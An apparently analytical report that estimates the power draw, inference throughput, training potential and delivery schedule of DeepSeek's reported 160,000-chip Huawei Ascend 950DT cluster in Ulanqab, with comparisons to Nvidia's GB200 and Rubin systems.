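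Epoch AI adds 14% to server power for all other computing equipment, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for its GB200 NVL72 rack. This would put DeepSeek's IT power at 285 MW using cabinets or 331 MW using servers. The 14% may be a little low for Huawei, which relies more on optical links than Nvidia does. But 14% of 250 MW is 35 MW, enough for 45 kW in each of the 625 communications cabinets, with about 7 MW left for storage and ordinary servers.

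The same 14% allowance explains the 1.79 kW per chip implied by Epoch AI's projection for Huawei's Horinger campus. Adding it to the cabinet's 1.56 kW gives 1.78 kW, and 75,600 chips at that rate draw about 135 MW, which matches the projection. Epoch AI almost certainly started from the cabinet's power figure, so its projection isn't independent evidence. The server's 1.81 kW, which includes fans but no outside network, is close to 1.79 kW only by coincidence.

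Huawei's previous system, CloudMatrix 384, provides a better check. It draws about 559 kW including networking and storage, according to Shilov's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. That is 1.46 kW for each of its Ascend 910C chips, which is somewhat less than the 1.78 kW estimated here for the 950DT but of the same order.

### Cooling and electrical losses

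A PUE of 1.1 to 1.3 is a reasonable range for a new site in Ulanqab. The upper end comes from the target of less than 1.3 that China's industry ministry set for new large data centers in July 2021, according to Intel (2022). The planners' call for less than 1.2 in Inner Mongolia is in the middle of the range.

The lower end of the PUE range is close to the best that operators achieve. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. 陶 reports that liquid cooling can cut cooling's share of a data center's energy use to 9%, which would give a PUE of about 1.10 if there were no other losses. The article is about Sugon, which sells liquid cooling, so 9% is best read as what a good installation can achieve.

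| Equipment counted | IT power | Facility power, PUE 1.1 | PUE 1.2 | PUE 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets only | 250 MW | 275 MW | 300 MW | 325 MW |
| Cabinets plus 14% | 285 MW | 314 MW | 342 MW | 371 MW |
| Servers only | 290 MW | 319 MW | 348 MW | 377 MW |
| Servers plus 14% | 331 MW | 364 MW | 397 MW | 430 MW |

The best estimate is 342 MW, or 2.1 kW per chip, for cabinets with the allowance and a PUE of 1.2. Envision's campus in the same city has a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for a million GPUs, according to Global Times. If both figures describe the finished campus, Envision is allowing 2 kW per GPU, which is nearly the same.

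The grid connection has to be sized for the PUE on the hottest day of the year, when cooling needs the most power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. DeepSeek has little record of running sites this large. If its peak PUE were 1.4, the cabinets and their allowance would need 399 MW.

PUE can also make air cooling look more efficient than it is, because fans inside a server count as computing equipment and their power raises the IT total, not the PUE. At a PUE of 1.2, a hall of Huawei's cabinets would draw 300 MW, while a hall of its servers with the same number of chips would draw 348 MW.

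### Electricity use over a year

A constant load of 250 MW uses 2.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year (250 MW × 8,760 hours). At the best estimate of 342 MW, the total would be 3.0 TWh.

At the typical 60 to 80% of capacity, the cluster would use 1.8 to 2.4 TWh a year. Inference could keep it toward the lower end, because fewer people use DeepSeek's models at night and the chips' arithmetic units are often idle during decode. But a company short of computing power has good reason to fill quiet hours with other work.

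DeepSeek would need transformers, backup power and a grid connection sized for the maximum, but its electricity bill would depend mostly on the average.

### Share of the gigawatt

The cluster's share of the site depends on whether the reported gigawatt refers to IT power or facility power. Global Times says DeepSeek is adding "1 gigawatt worth of compute", which suggests IT power. The Russian site ServerNews, in *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), describes a data center campus with a capacity of 1 GW, which suggests facility power. Both paraphrase the same Bloomberg report, and ServerNews also places Ulanqab northeast of Beijing instead of northwest, so neither wording establishes which kind of power is meant.

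If the site's gigawatt is IT power, the cluster's 250 to 331 MW of IT power would take up 25 to 33% of it. If the gigawatt is facility power, the cluster would use 275 to 430 MW, or 28 to 43%. Dividing the cluster's facility power by a gigawatt of IT power would overstate its share.

The same figures show how many 950DTs the whole gigawatt could support:

| What the gigawatt measures | Cabinets only | Cabinets plus 14% |
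|---|---|---|
| IT power | 640,000 chips | 561,000 chips |
| Facility power, PUE 1.2 | 533,000 chips | 468,000 chips |

The site would have power for another 308,000 to 480,000 chips beyond the first 160,000. Nobody has reported an order for them. 凤凰网 says only that DeepSeek may expand the site's computing power later.

The rest might not be 950DTs. According to Lockwood, Huawei plans to release a successor, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027. That is well before the earliest reported opening date. A chip with a different power draw would change the count.

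If leased capacity accounted for half of the gigawatt, a 342 MW cluster would take up about two thirds of DeepSeek's own site.

### Operations and bandwidth per kilowatt

Huawei's cabinet delivers about a quarter as much FP8 compute per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller.

Shilov gives the Nvidia rack's power as 145 kW and CloudMatrix 384's dense BF16 peak as 300 PFLOPS. He calls that peak "166% higher" than the Nvidia rack's, but he must mean 166% of it, because Patel and colleagues describe CloudMatrix's peak as almost double. The Nvidia rack's dense peak is then about 180 PFLOPS in BF16 and 360 PFLOPS in FP8, which is twice as fast. This agrees with the 720 PFLOPS Nvidia advertises for FP8 with sparsity, which doubles the dense figure.

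| Peak per kilowatt, dense | FP8 | BF16 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 650E server | 0.44 PFLOPS | 0.23 PFLOPS | 2.2 TB/s |
| Atlas 950 cabinet | 0.59 PFLOPS | 0.31 PFLOPS | 2.6 TB/s |
| CloudMatrix 384 | no FP8 mode | 0.54 PFLOPS | 2.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 2.5 PFLOPS | 1.2 PFLOPS | 4.0 TB/s |

Per kilowatt, Nvidia's GB200 rack has 4.2 times the FP8 compute of Huawei's cabinet but only about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth. GB200 racks would need about 59 MW to match the DeepSeek cluster's 147 EFLOPS and about 161 MW to match its 640 PB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 250 MW for Huawei's cabinets. The bandwidth comparison is more relevant to decode.

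CloudMatrix, Huawei's older system, has about 70% more BF16 compute per kilowatt than the new cabinet, even though its power figure includes networking and storage and the cabinet's does not. The 950DT's smaller compute dies are probably one reason. In practice, the new chip's FP8 mode makes up the difference. The new cabinet would run an FP8 model at up to 0.59 PFLOPS per kilowatt. CloudMatrix would have to process the same model in BF16, at 0.54, or convert it to 8-bit integers.

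Nvidia's lead is larger in 4-bit formats, which operators often use for inference. The Atlas 950 cabinet reaches 1.14 PFLOPS per kilowatt in FP4. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's newer B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS per chip, so a rack of 72 totals 972 PFLOPS. 陶 gives the power of a B300 rack as 130 to 140 kW in one place and about 180 kW in another. Multiplying the chip's 1,400 watts by 72 and by Epoch AI's server factor gives 154 kW, which falls between them. At 130 to 180 kW, Nvidia's rack has about five to six and a half times the Atlas 950's FP4 compute per kilowatt.

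The gap will widen again with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. 陶 lists 1,800 to 2,300 watts for a Rubin chip, so by the same method a rack of 72 would draw about 200 to 250 kW. Tom's Hardware lists the rack at 1.2 EFLOPS in FP8, which would give it eight to ten times the compute per kilowatt of Huawei's cabinet. Xu put a full SuperPoD's computing power at 6.7 times that of this rack, but the SuperPoD's 128 compute cabinets would draw 12.8 MW, 50 to 65 times as much as the rack.

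Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. The gain in peak FP8 is only about twofold by these estimates, so Nvidia probably based its figure on 4-bit arithmetic or on the speed of running actual models.

### What Ulanqab's electricity changes

Poor efficiency matters less in China than it would in the United States. Patel and colleagues argue that Chinese AI companies are short of chips but not power, because China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has. By their reasoning, DeepSeek can accept chips that use four times the electricity for the same arithmetic, because it is able to buy them.

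Data centers in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, pay about a third as much for electricity as they would in Beijing, according to a Chinese report that Global Times cites. If Ulanqab's price is similar, the electricity for a given amount of FP8 compute would cost about 1.4 times as much on Huawei's cabinets there as on GB200 racks in Beijing, instead of 4.2 times as much at equal electricity prices. For a given amount of memory bandwidth, it would cost about half as much.

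DeepSeek may not get such a low price. The Hohhot price depends partly on power lines that run directly from wind farms to data centers, and there are no reports of DeepSeek arranging one. Electricity also costs little compared with the chips. At 1.8 to 2.4 TWh a year, each 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour adds 180 to 240 million yuan to the annual bill, about half a percent of the 40 billion yuan at which 虎嗅网 valued the order.

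A cold climate can reduce the site's power needs only by reducing the power used for cooling, and cheap electricity doesn't reduce them at all. Lowering the PUE from 1.3 to 1.1 would save 50 MW on 250 MW of IT power, but the IT equipment would still draw 250 MW even with perfect cooling.

Wind and solar would reduce the cluster's emissions. They supply 67% of the area's electricity, according to Envision, which has an interest in the figure because it sells wind turbines and runs a data center there. If DeepSeek drew the same mix from the grid, the remaining third of its consumption, or about 0.6 to 0.8 TWh a year, would come from other sources, probably mostly coal.

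A yearly average also doesn't show the hours with little wind or sun. The cluster would run day and night, so it would need batteries or other power plants during those hours. Envision is building wind farms, dedicated lines and energy storage for its campus. DeepSeek has announced nothing comparable, and it would share the local grid with more than a dozen other companies with data center projects in the city.

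## How much of the peak would be usable

If DeepSeek used all 160,000 chips to generate text with V4-Pro, the larger of its two V4 models, the cluster would probably produce 140 to 390 million tokens per second. That is 10 to 26% of what the chips could produce at their combined peak of 147 EFLOPS. Reading prompts would use about 28% of the peak. These estimates rest on measurements of an older Huawei chip, because no well-documented public figure exists for V4's speed on the 950DT.

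The rest of the peak is unused while chips wait for parameters from memory, data from other chips, or a busier chip to finish its share of the work. Two simple formulas give the amount of work the chips could do if only arithmetic or only memory limited them.

### The compute limit

Tokens per second = chips × peak × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters)

The formula counts active parameters because both V4 models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token. V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active.

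The formula should use the chip's FP8 peak, even though V4 stores most of its expert parameters in FP4. The chip multiplies those parameters by 8-bit intermediate results, and DeepSeek notes that existing hardware does this no faster than it multiplies two FP8 numbers.

At 100% utilization, the cluster could process 147 × 10^18 ÷ (2 × 49 × 10^9) = 1.5 billion tokens per second with V4-Pro, or about 9,400 per chip. With V4-Flash, it could process 5.7 billion tokens per second.

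The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer, so the formula underestimates the arithmetic needed for long texts. The error is smaller for V4 than for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2.

### The bandwidth limit

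Tokens per second = total memory bandwidth × achieved share ÷ bytes read per token

The layer sizes in DeepSeek's report imply that about 24 billion of V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters belong to the experts chosen for each token. At half a byte each, they take up 12 GB. The other 25 billion take about a byte each, so generating a token without batching requires reading 37 GB of weights. If the chips achieved 60% of their combined 640 PB/s of memory bandwidth, they would generate only 10 million tokens per second without batching.

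Serving many users together lets their tokens share each read, but different users' tokens need different experts. V4-Pro has 384 experts in each layer. In a 64-chip cabinet, each chip could hold six of them per layer, plus a full copy of the parameters that every token uses. When the cabinet is busy, nearly every expert is in use, so each chip reads everything it holds at every step. That is again 37 GB, because a single token also uses six experts per layer. With 40 users per chip, the chip reads 0.9 GB per token.

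| Limit for 160,000 chips, million tokens per second | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, 100% of peak | 1,500 | 5,700 |
| Compute, 28% of peak | 420 | 1,600 |
| Bandwidth, 1 user per chip | 10 | 44 |
| Bandwidth, 16 users per chip | 170 | 710 |
| Bandwidth, 40 users per chip | 420 | 1,800 |

For V4-Pro, the compute and bandwidth limits meet at about 40 users per chip if the chips achieve 28% of their peak compute and 60% of their bandwidth. Beyond that, more users would add little to the total output and slow everyone down.

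Long conversations lower the bandwidth limit because fewer users fit in a chip's memory. DeepSeek says V4-Pro stores a million tokens of context in about 2% of the memory a common older design would need. With V4-Pro's 61 layers, the older design would need 250 GB, so V4-Pro needs about 5 GB. Once 37 GB of parameters are loaded, a 96 GB chip has room for about 11 million-token conversations, and a 144 GB chip has room for about 21.

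Memory also affects which machine DeepSeek would choose. V4-Pro's parameters take up about 800 GB, slightly too much for one Atlas 650E, so DeepSeek would have to spread the model over at least two of those servers or use a cabinet.

### What Huawei's older chips achieved

The best public measurements of a DeepSeek model on Huawei hardware come from Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. They ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, on 256 chips of the older Ascend 910 generation, with 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They converted the model to 8-bit integers because those chips have no FP8 mode.

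In prefill, each chip processed 5,655 tokens per second. At 74 billion operations per token, that is 418 TFLOPS, or 28% of the 1,504 TFLOPS peak that the paper's efficiency figures imply. In decode, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, which is only 10% of the peak. The same calculation works for the Nvidia results that the paper cites, some of them from SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models:

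| DeepSeek-R1, tokens per second per chip | Prefill | Share of peak | Decode | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, Huawei's software | 5,655 | 28% | 1,943 | 10% |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 24% | 2,172 | 8% |
| H800, DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 15% | 1,850 | 7% |
| H800, DeepSeek's profiling test | 7,839 | 29% | 2,325 | 9% |

Low utilization in decode is therefore normal on Nvidia's chips too. Huawei's slight lead in the table is weaker evidence, since employees of Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow wrote the paper and took the Nvidia figures from other publications. The decode tests also used different batch sizes, with 96 users per chip for Huawei and 128 for two of the three Nvidia results.

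Huawei's decode figure also depends on how often drafted tokens are accepted. The system drafts one extra token at each step and keeps it if it passes a check by the full model. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of the drafts would be accepted, for an average of 1.7 tokens per step. A lower rate in real use would reduce throughput.

Serving each user faster reduces total output. The 1,943 tokens per second applies when each user waits about 50 milliseconds per token, or gets about 20 tokens per second. To cut the wait to 15 milliseconds, Zuo and colleagues had to reduce the batch to eight users per chip, and output fell to 538 tokens per second.

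Memory bandwidth alone can't explain the 10%. At 1.7 tokens per step and 49 milliseconds per token, each step took about 84 milliseconds. Shilov lists the 910C with 128 GB of memory and 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth, so a chip could have read its entire memory twice in each step. Communication, uneven loads and the many small operations between matrix multiplications must have taken much of that time. A real cluster will fall below both the compute and bandwidth limits, so a measured result is a better starting point than either formula.

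### From the older chip to the 950DT

There are two reasonable ways to scale the older decode result to V4-Pro on the 950DT:

- **By compute:** the 950DT in Huawei's cabinet has 61% of the older chip's 8-bit peak, and V4-Pro has 32% more active parameters than R1. That gives about 900 tokens per second per chip, or 143 million for the cluster.
- **By bandwidth:** the 950DT has 25% more bandwidth, and V4-Pro reads about as many bytes per token as R1 did in 8-bit form. That gives about 2,430 tokens per second per chip, or 389 million for the cluster.

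Huawei's claim is near the top of this range. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, an investment newsletter, reports Huawei's figure of 19.6 million tokens per second for a full SuperPoD, or about 2,390 per chip. Huawei says this is 26.5 times the performance of CloudMatrix 384. The new system has 21.3 times as many chips, so the gain per chip is 24%, almost exactly the increase in memory bandwidth. Huawei probably projected the figure from the older system's results, so it doesn't independently support the higher estimate.

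Tests on Nvidia's H20 provide a better check. To comply with export rules, Nvidia cut that chip's arithmetic speed well below even the 950DT's, but it left the memory fast. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 4,670 output tokens per second from each eight-chip H20 server, or 584 per chip, at 27.4 milliseconds per token. Zuo and colleagues' result at the closest latency, 24.6 milliseconds, scales to between 450 and 1,220 tokens per second per chip for V4-Pro on the 950DT. The H20 falls inside that range despite its weaker arithmetic, so the compute-scaled estimate is probably too low if Huawei's software is about as good.

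The H20 test also somewhat supports the assumption that 60% of memory bandwidth is usable. LMSYS spread the experts over 16 chips, so each chip had to read about 73 GB of parameters at every step. Reading that much every 27.4 milliseconds takes 2.7 TB/s, compared with the 2.4 TB/s assumed for the 950DT. If the test drafted extra tokens, each step would have lasted longer and the true rate would be lower.

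There is little evidence from the Ascend 950 itself. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) includes a detailed trace of V4-Flash running on the 950DT. The trace shows the chips overlapping communication with arithmetic, but the article gives no tokens per second for them. Shan, Quilici and Chen, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, said they had Huawei performance figures and planned to publish them later.

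BestHub's *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China's AI Chip Landscape* gives a speed of 4,700 tokens per second per card, but without identifying the model or who measured it, so the figure is too vague to use. Reaching that speed would take about half of a cabinet-grade chip's FP8 peak for V4-Pro, five times the share in the 2025 decode test, and about 13% for V4-Flash.

### Prompts would take most of the chips

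The total of 140 to 390 million tokens per second assumes that every chip does decode. The same chips would also have to process prompts, because the reported order contains no separate chips for prefill. Scaling the 2025 prefill result by compute gives about 2,600 prompt tokens per second per 950DT for V4-Pro.

If a typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a mix that SemiAnalysis uses in its chat tests, prefill takes one chip about 3.1 seconds and decode takes the equivalent of 0.4 to 1.1 seconds. DeepSeek would then have to assign 73 to 88% of its chips to prefill. The cluster could complete 38,000 to 46,000 requests per second, producing 38 to 46 million output tokens per second.

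Reusing earlier work would let DeepSeek's cluster complete far more requests. Many prompts begin with text that the system has already processed, such as the previous turns of a conversation, and DeepSeek stores the results on disk. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, reusing stored results for 90% of the input tokens made prefill 2.28 times as fast. With the same gain, the cluster could complete 65,000 to 91,000 requests per second.

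A cluster of only 950DTs is still an odd choice for prompts this long, since the cheaper 950PR could do the prefill about as quickly. DeepSeek may expect to reuse most of its input, which would leave less prefill to do.

### What 1 TB/s between chips means

The SuperPoD's network has three levels, according to Epoch AI. It connects 64 chips within a cabinet, then 16 cabinets into a group of 1,024 chips. A further layer of switches joins eight groups to connect all 8,192 chips. Nearby chips have short, direct connections, while data for a distant chip makes several hops over links shared with other chips.

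The roadmap's 2 TB/s per chip is 1 TB/s in each direction. A chip can send at most that much into the network in total, and its rate to any single chip may be lower. In a pair of Atlas 650E servers, for example, a chip can send 840 GB/s overall, but its direct link to each of the other 15 chips appears to carry only 56 GB/s.

Every chip in Nvidia's 72-chip racks can send 900 GB/s to the others in the rack at the same time, without the shared network becoming a bottleneck. The rate drops to 100 GB/s outside the rack. Epoch AI points out that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge its network under load, such as the total rate at which one half of a SuperPoD can send data to the other half.

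Mixture-of-experts models may suit Huawei's design because they can use many chips without sending much data per operation. Spreading the experts across chips gives each chip fewer parameters to store and read, but the chips then have to send tokens to the right experts and collect the results. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro does 6,144 operations for every byte it transfers this way. A chip can therefore transfer the data while it computes, without slowing down, if it has 1 GB/s of network bandwidth for every 6.1 TFLOPS of compute.

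By this rule, a cabinet-grade 950DT needs about 150 GB/s of bandwidth and can send 840 GB/s, so the transfers would fit even if congestion cut that bandwidth to a fifth. Nvidia's GB200, with a dense FP8 peak of about 5,000 TFLOPS, needs about 810 GB/s, which is available inside the rack but not outside it. Huawei's chips are easier to keep supplied with data partly because they do much less arithmetic per second.

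The rule covers bandwidth but not delay. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has said that 96% of the messages in this kind of workload are two bytes long. The number of messages a chip can handle per second may therefore matter more than the bandwidth of its links. Delays are harder to hide in decode because each step gives the chip little arithmetic to do while it waits.

V4-Pro can also avoid the weakest part of the network. Its 384 experts per layer fit in one cabinet with six on each chip, or in six cabinets with one on each chip. DeepSeek could run separate copies of the model within groups of 1,024 chips and send almost no expert traffic through the top layer of switches, so inference hardly depends on whether Huawei delivers the 8,192-chip version.

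### Whether larger systems make up for weaker chips

Huawei competes with Nvidia by connecting more chips. SemiAnalysis endorsed this approach for CloudMatrix 384 in 2025, arguing that using five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack "more than offsets" each chip being only a third as fast. Zuo and colleagues also support the approach, crediting CloudMatrix's fast links with keeping communication delays from dominating.

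Epoch AI thinks the real performance gap with Nvidia is probably wider than the gap in specifications, mainly because CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. It also expects performance on Huawei's larger networks to depend more on where the chips sit and how well the software arranges the work. Epoch AI accepts that good system engineering could narrow the gap, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that the gap would close.

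The two sides are partly answering different questions. When one Huawei system is compared with one Nvidia rack, having five times as many chips can make up for each chip being slower. But DeepSeek plans to use a fixed number of chips, so joining the 160,000 into larger groups could increase only the share of peak compute they use, not the peak itself.

That gain can be large. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives 1,599 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · GPU 对比* gives 9,584 tokens per second per chip for the GB200 rack when each user gets 42. The chips are nearly the same, but the B200 usually comes in eight-chip servers and the GB200 in racks of 72. Other settings may account for part of the sixfold difference, though Shan and colleagues also found the rack up to five times as fast in an early test.

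This makes DeepSeek's choice between Huawei's cabinet and its eight-chip server more important than the 14% difference in total compute suggests. Most of Nvidia's benefit came from linking 72 chips, not thousands, and Huawei's cabinet links 64. The cabinet may not bring the same gain, though, because its internal network differs from Nvidia's.

The evidence that Huawei's software can serve DeepSeek's models is better than Epoch AI's general view suggests. Shan and colleagues found that only CANN and CUDA worked properly with V4 on the day of its release. A year earlier, only CUDA had worked for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They also report that DeepSeek has served part of its own V4 traffic on Huawei chips since launch.

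DeepSeek adapted some of its methods to Huawei's hardware before the release. It divides the experts into small groups so that a chip can work on one group while receiving data for the next. On Nvidia and Ascend chips, this made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it was in strong versions without the grouping. DeepSeek also warned that keeping compute, memory and network busy at once can push a chip to its power limit and force it to slow down, which is another reason not to expect the full peak.

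Huawei said on launch day that all its linked Ascend systems supported V4 (Zhang, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*). Open-source tools cover at least part of the range. SGLang's documentation has settings for running V4-Flash on 8 or 16 of Huawei's older A3 cards at 50 milliseconds per token. But support doesn't guarantee speed. AMD's MI355X could run V4-Pro on release day, but each user got only one or two tokens per second. Better software made it more than 100 times as fast within a month.

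Even on Nvidia's well-supported B200, software improvements alone raised V4-Pro's output per megawatt from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second in six weeks. Huawei's chips could improve in the same way after DeepSeek installs them. According to Epoch AI, this might happen as Chinese developers run demanding models on Ascend chips, find the bottlenecks and help Huawei fix them. DeepSeek would have a strong reason to take part because it would have 160,000 of the chips and is short of computing power.

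### Training: the arithmetic and DeepSeek's record

DeepSeek reportedly has no current plans to train models on these chips, but a hypothetical training run shows their scale. Running for 90 days at 35% utilization, the cluster would perform about 4 × 10^26 operations in FP8 (147 × 10^18 operations per second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds), or about 2 × 10^26 in BF16. The 35% is assumed, not measured on Huawei hardware.

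DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens before refining it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as inference, so this stage needed about 10^25 operations. At its theoretical peak, the planned cluster could do that much work in a little over two days.

Training is harder to spread over so many chips. Thousands of copies of a model can serve users independently, but chips training one model have to keep exchanging results, and that traffic would have to cross between SuperPoDs. Huawei's claims for the new system are also more modest for training. Convequity reports that Huawei claims a 17-fold training gain over CloudMatrix 384 from 21.3 times as many chips, which would make each new chip about 20% slower at training than the old one.

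DeepSeek's best-known attempt to train on Ascend chips, for a model called R2, failed. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The attempt used older chips and software, but it shows that peak speed wasn't the only problem.

The 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro was reportedly post-trained on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and usually takes much less computing than that initial training. If the report is right, Huawei's hardware and software can now handle some training work on a very large model. But 1,000 chips is less than 1% of the planned cluster, and success at that size is weak evidence of how well 160,000 chips would train a new model from scratch.

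Chips used only for inference can also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, which is inference, and then learns from the better ones. DeepSeek's V4 report describes a system that can pause this generation for more urgent work and resume it later without losing the tokens already generated. DeepSeek could use the Huawei chips to generate answers when few customers are online, and update the model's parameters on Nvidia chips elsewhere.

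## How many chips Huawei can deliver, and by when

DeepSeek would probably have 64,000 to 107,000 of its 160,000 chips (30,000 to 50,000 H100e) by the end of 2027, and 96,000 to 160,000 (45,000 to 74,000 H100e) by the middle of 2028. This assumes that Huawei makes about 320,000 950DTs a year and that DeepSeek gets between a fifth and a third of them, starting in January 2027.

### What Bloomberg's sources expect

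Shortages of advanced memory and other components could limit Huawei's 950DT output to the "low hundreds of thousands" in 2026, according to Outlook Business's account of the September report. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a fuller version of Bloomberg's text in Ukrainian, reports that filling the order could take more than a year. DeepSeek wants more of Huawei's best chips than Huawei can currently make, and Huawei also has other customers to supply and is trying to export small quantities.

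Judging by that last remark, Bloomberg's sources seem to expect DeepSeek to get less than half of Huawei's output. At 320,000 chips a year, half would fill the order in exactly a year.

One person familiar with Huawei's production also told Bloomberg that China might have several clusters of this size by the time DeepSeek's opens. Two years of output at 320,000 chips a year would be enough for four, including DeepSeek's.

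### From memory wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI reached a similar figure for 2026 by a different method, which starts from the supply of memory. Its model covers two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. CXMT is the country's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory chips that are stacked to make HBM. The steps below follow Epoch AI's published assumptions, with the wafer totals and the yield calculated backward from its result.

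1. **Wafers:** CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when the rate was still low. A full year at 30,000 a month would be 360,000 wafers. Epoch AI says its timing assumptions cut output to a quarter, which leaves about 90,000.
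2. **Huawei's share:** Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, or about 67,500 wafers' worth. XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, adding 9,000. The total is 76,500 wafers.
3. **Yield:** Epoch AI's result of 240,000 chips needs 960,000 memory stacks, because each 950DT has four. That is 12.5 stacks per wafer. With eight memory dies in a stack, about 100 dies from each wafer end up in a finished chip.
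4. **Chips:** 960,000 stacks divided by four gives 240,000 chips.

If a memory die measures about 120 square millimetres, which is a guess, a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 500 of them, so a hundred dies per wafer means only a fifth reach a finished chip. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports a similar yield of 20 to 30% for CXMT's newest memory, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix.

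Epoch AI adds 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory, for a total of 320,000. DeepSeek's order equals half of that.

The 80,000-chip estimate is much less reliable than the 240,000 estimate. Epoch AI took the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly supply restricted memory to China and counted everything above their normal sales as smuggled memory. It assumed that the memory cost $15 per gigabyte and that Huawei received 80% of it, and it calls the result highly speculative. Reuters' sources say that memory bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. If Huawei paid $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would cover only about 27,000 chips.

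Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory doesn't help much. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before American export controls took effect, but these were mostly an older type that holds 16 GB per stack and is too slow for the 950DT. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains of the stockpile in 2026 on the older 910C.

All these figures assume that only memory limits production. If SMIC can't make enough compute dies, or Huawei's suppliers can't package enough chips, 240,000 is an upper limit for chips with Chinese memory.

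### Why the model assumes 96 GB

Huawei's documentation shows four memory stacks on the 950DT. A 144 GB chip with one faulty stack switched off would have 108 GB and only 3 TB/s of bandwidth. Epoch AI therefore concludes that the 96 GB version probably has four shorter stacks, each with eight memory dies instead of twelve.

CXMT is also more likely to be able to mass-produce the shorter stacks, because every extra layer adds a chance for a defect to ruin the whole stack.

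The amount of memory per chip has a large effect on how many chips Huawei can deliver. The memory dies in 240,000 chips with 96 GB each would be enough for only 160,000 chips with 144 GB, even if the taller stacks had no extra losses. If DeepSeek insisted on the 144 GB version, its order would use all the Chinese-made HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to have for 2026.

### A small share of Huawei's output, and a tiny one of Nvidia's

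Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026: 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Together they would provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s. DeepSeek's planned cluster, at 74,000 H100 equivalents, would be about 8% of that. Epoch AI appears to rate the 950DT at the roadmap's full 1 PFLOPS, and rating the cluster the same way raises its share to 9%.

Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100e. The cluster would equal about 0.3% of that, or a little over a day's output.

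The cluster's share of Nvidia's output is nearly three times as large when measured by memory bandwidth, but still only about 0.9%. These comparisons slightly overstate the cluster's share, because most of its chips would arrive in 2027 or later, when Nvidia will be shipping more.

### News since September

The most important news is Reuters's report on 28 October that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E memory, an advanced generation of HBM, within two months. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had already described production in small quantities, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

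This timing casts doubt on the estimate of 240,000 chips in 2026. With a five-month lag, a wafer that CXMT starts in November becomes a finished chip in April. Nearly all the 950DTs that Huawei finishes in 2026 would therefore need CXMT's earlier memory, its trial output of HBM3E, or foreign memory. Epoch AI assumes that the previous generation, HBM3, is good enough. If it isn't, much of the 2026 output will be delayed until 2027.

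There is some reason to doubt that the 950DT's memory is fast enough to reach 4 TB/s. Each of its four stacks would have to supply 1 TB/s, and standard HBM3 supplies about 0.82. One of Reuters' sources said that even CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. At the standard HBM3 speed, a 950DT would have 3.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and DeepSeek's cluster would have about 520 PB/s instead of 640. However, the 950DT uses Huawei's own memory design, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026), so the standard speeds may not apply.

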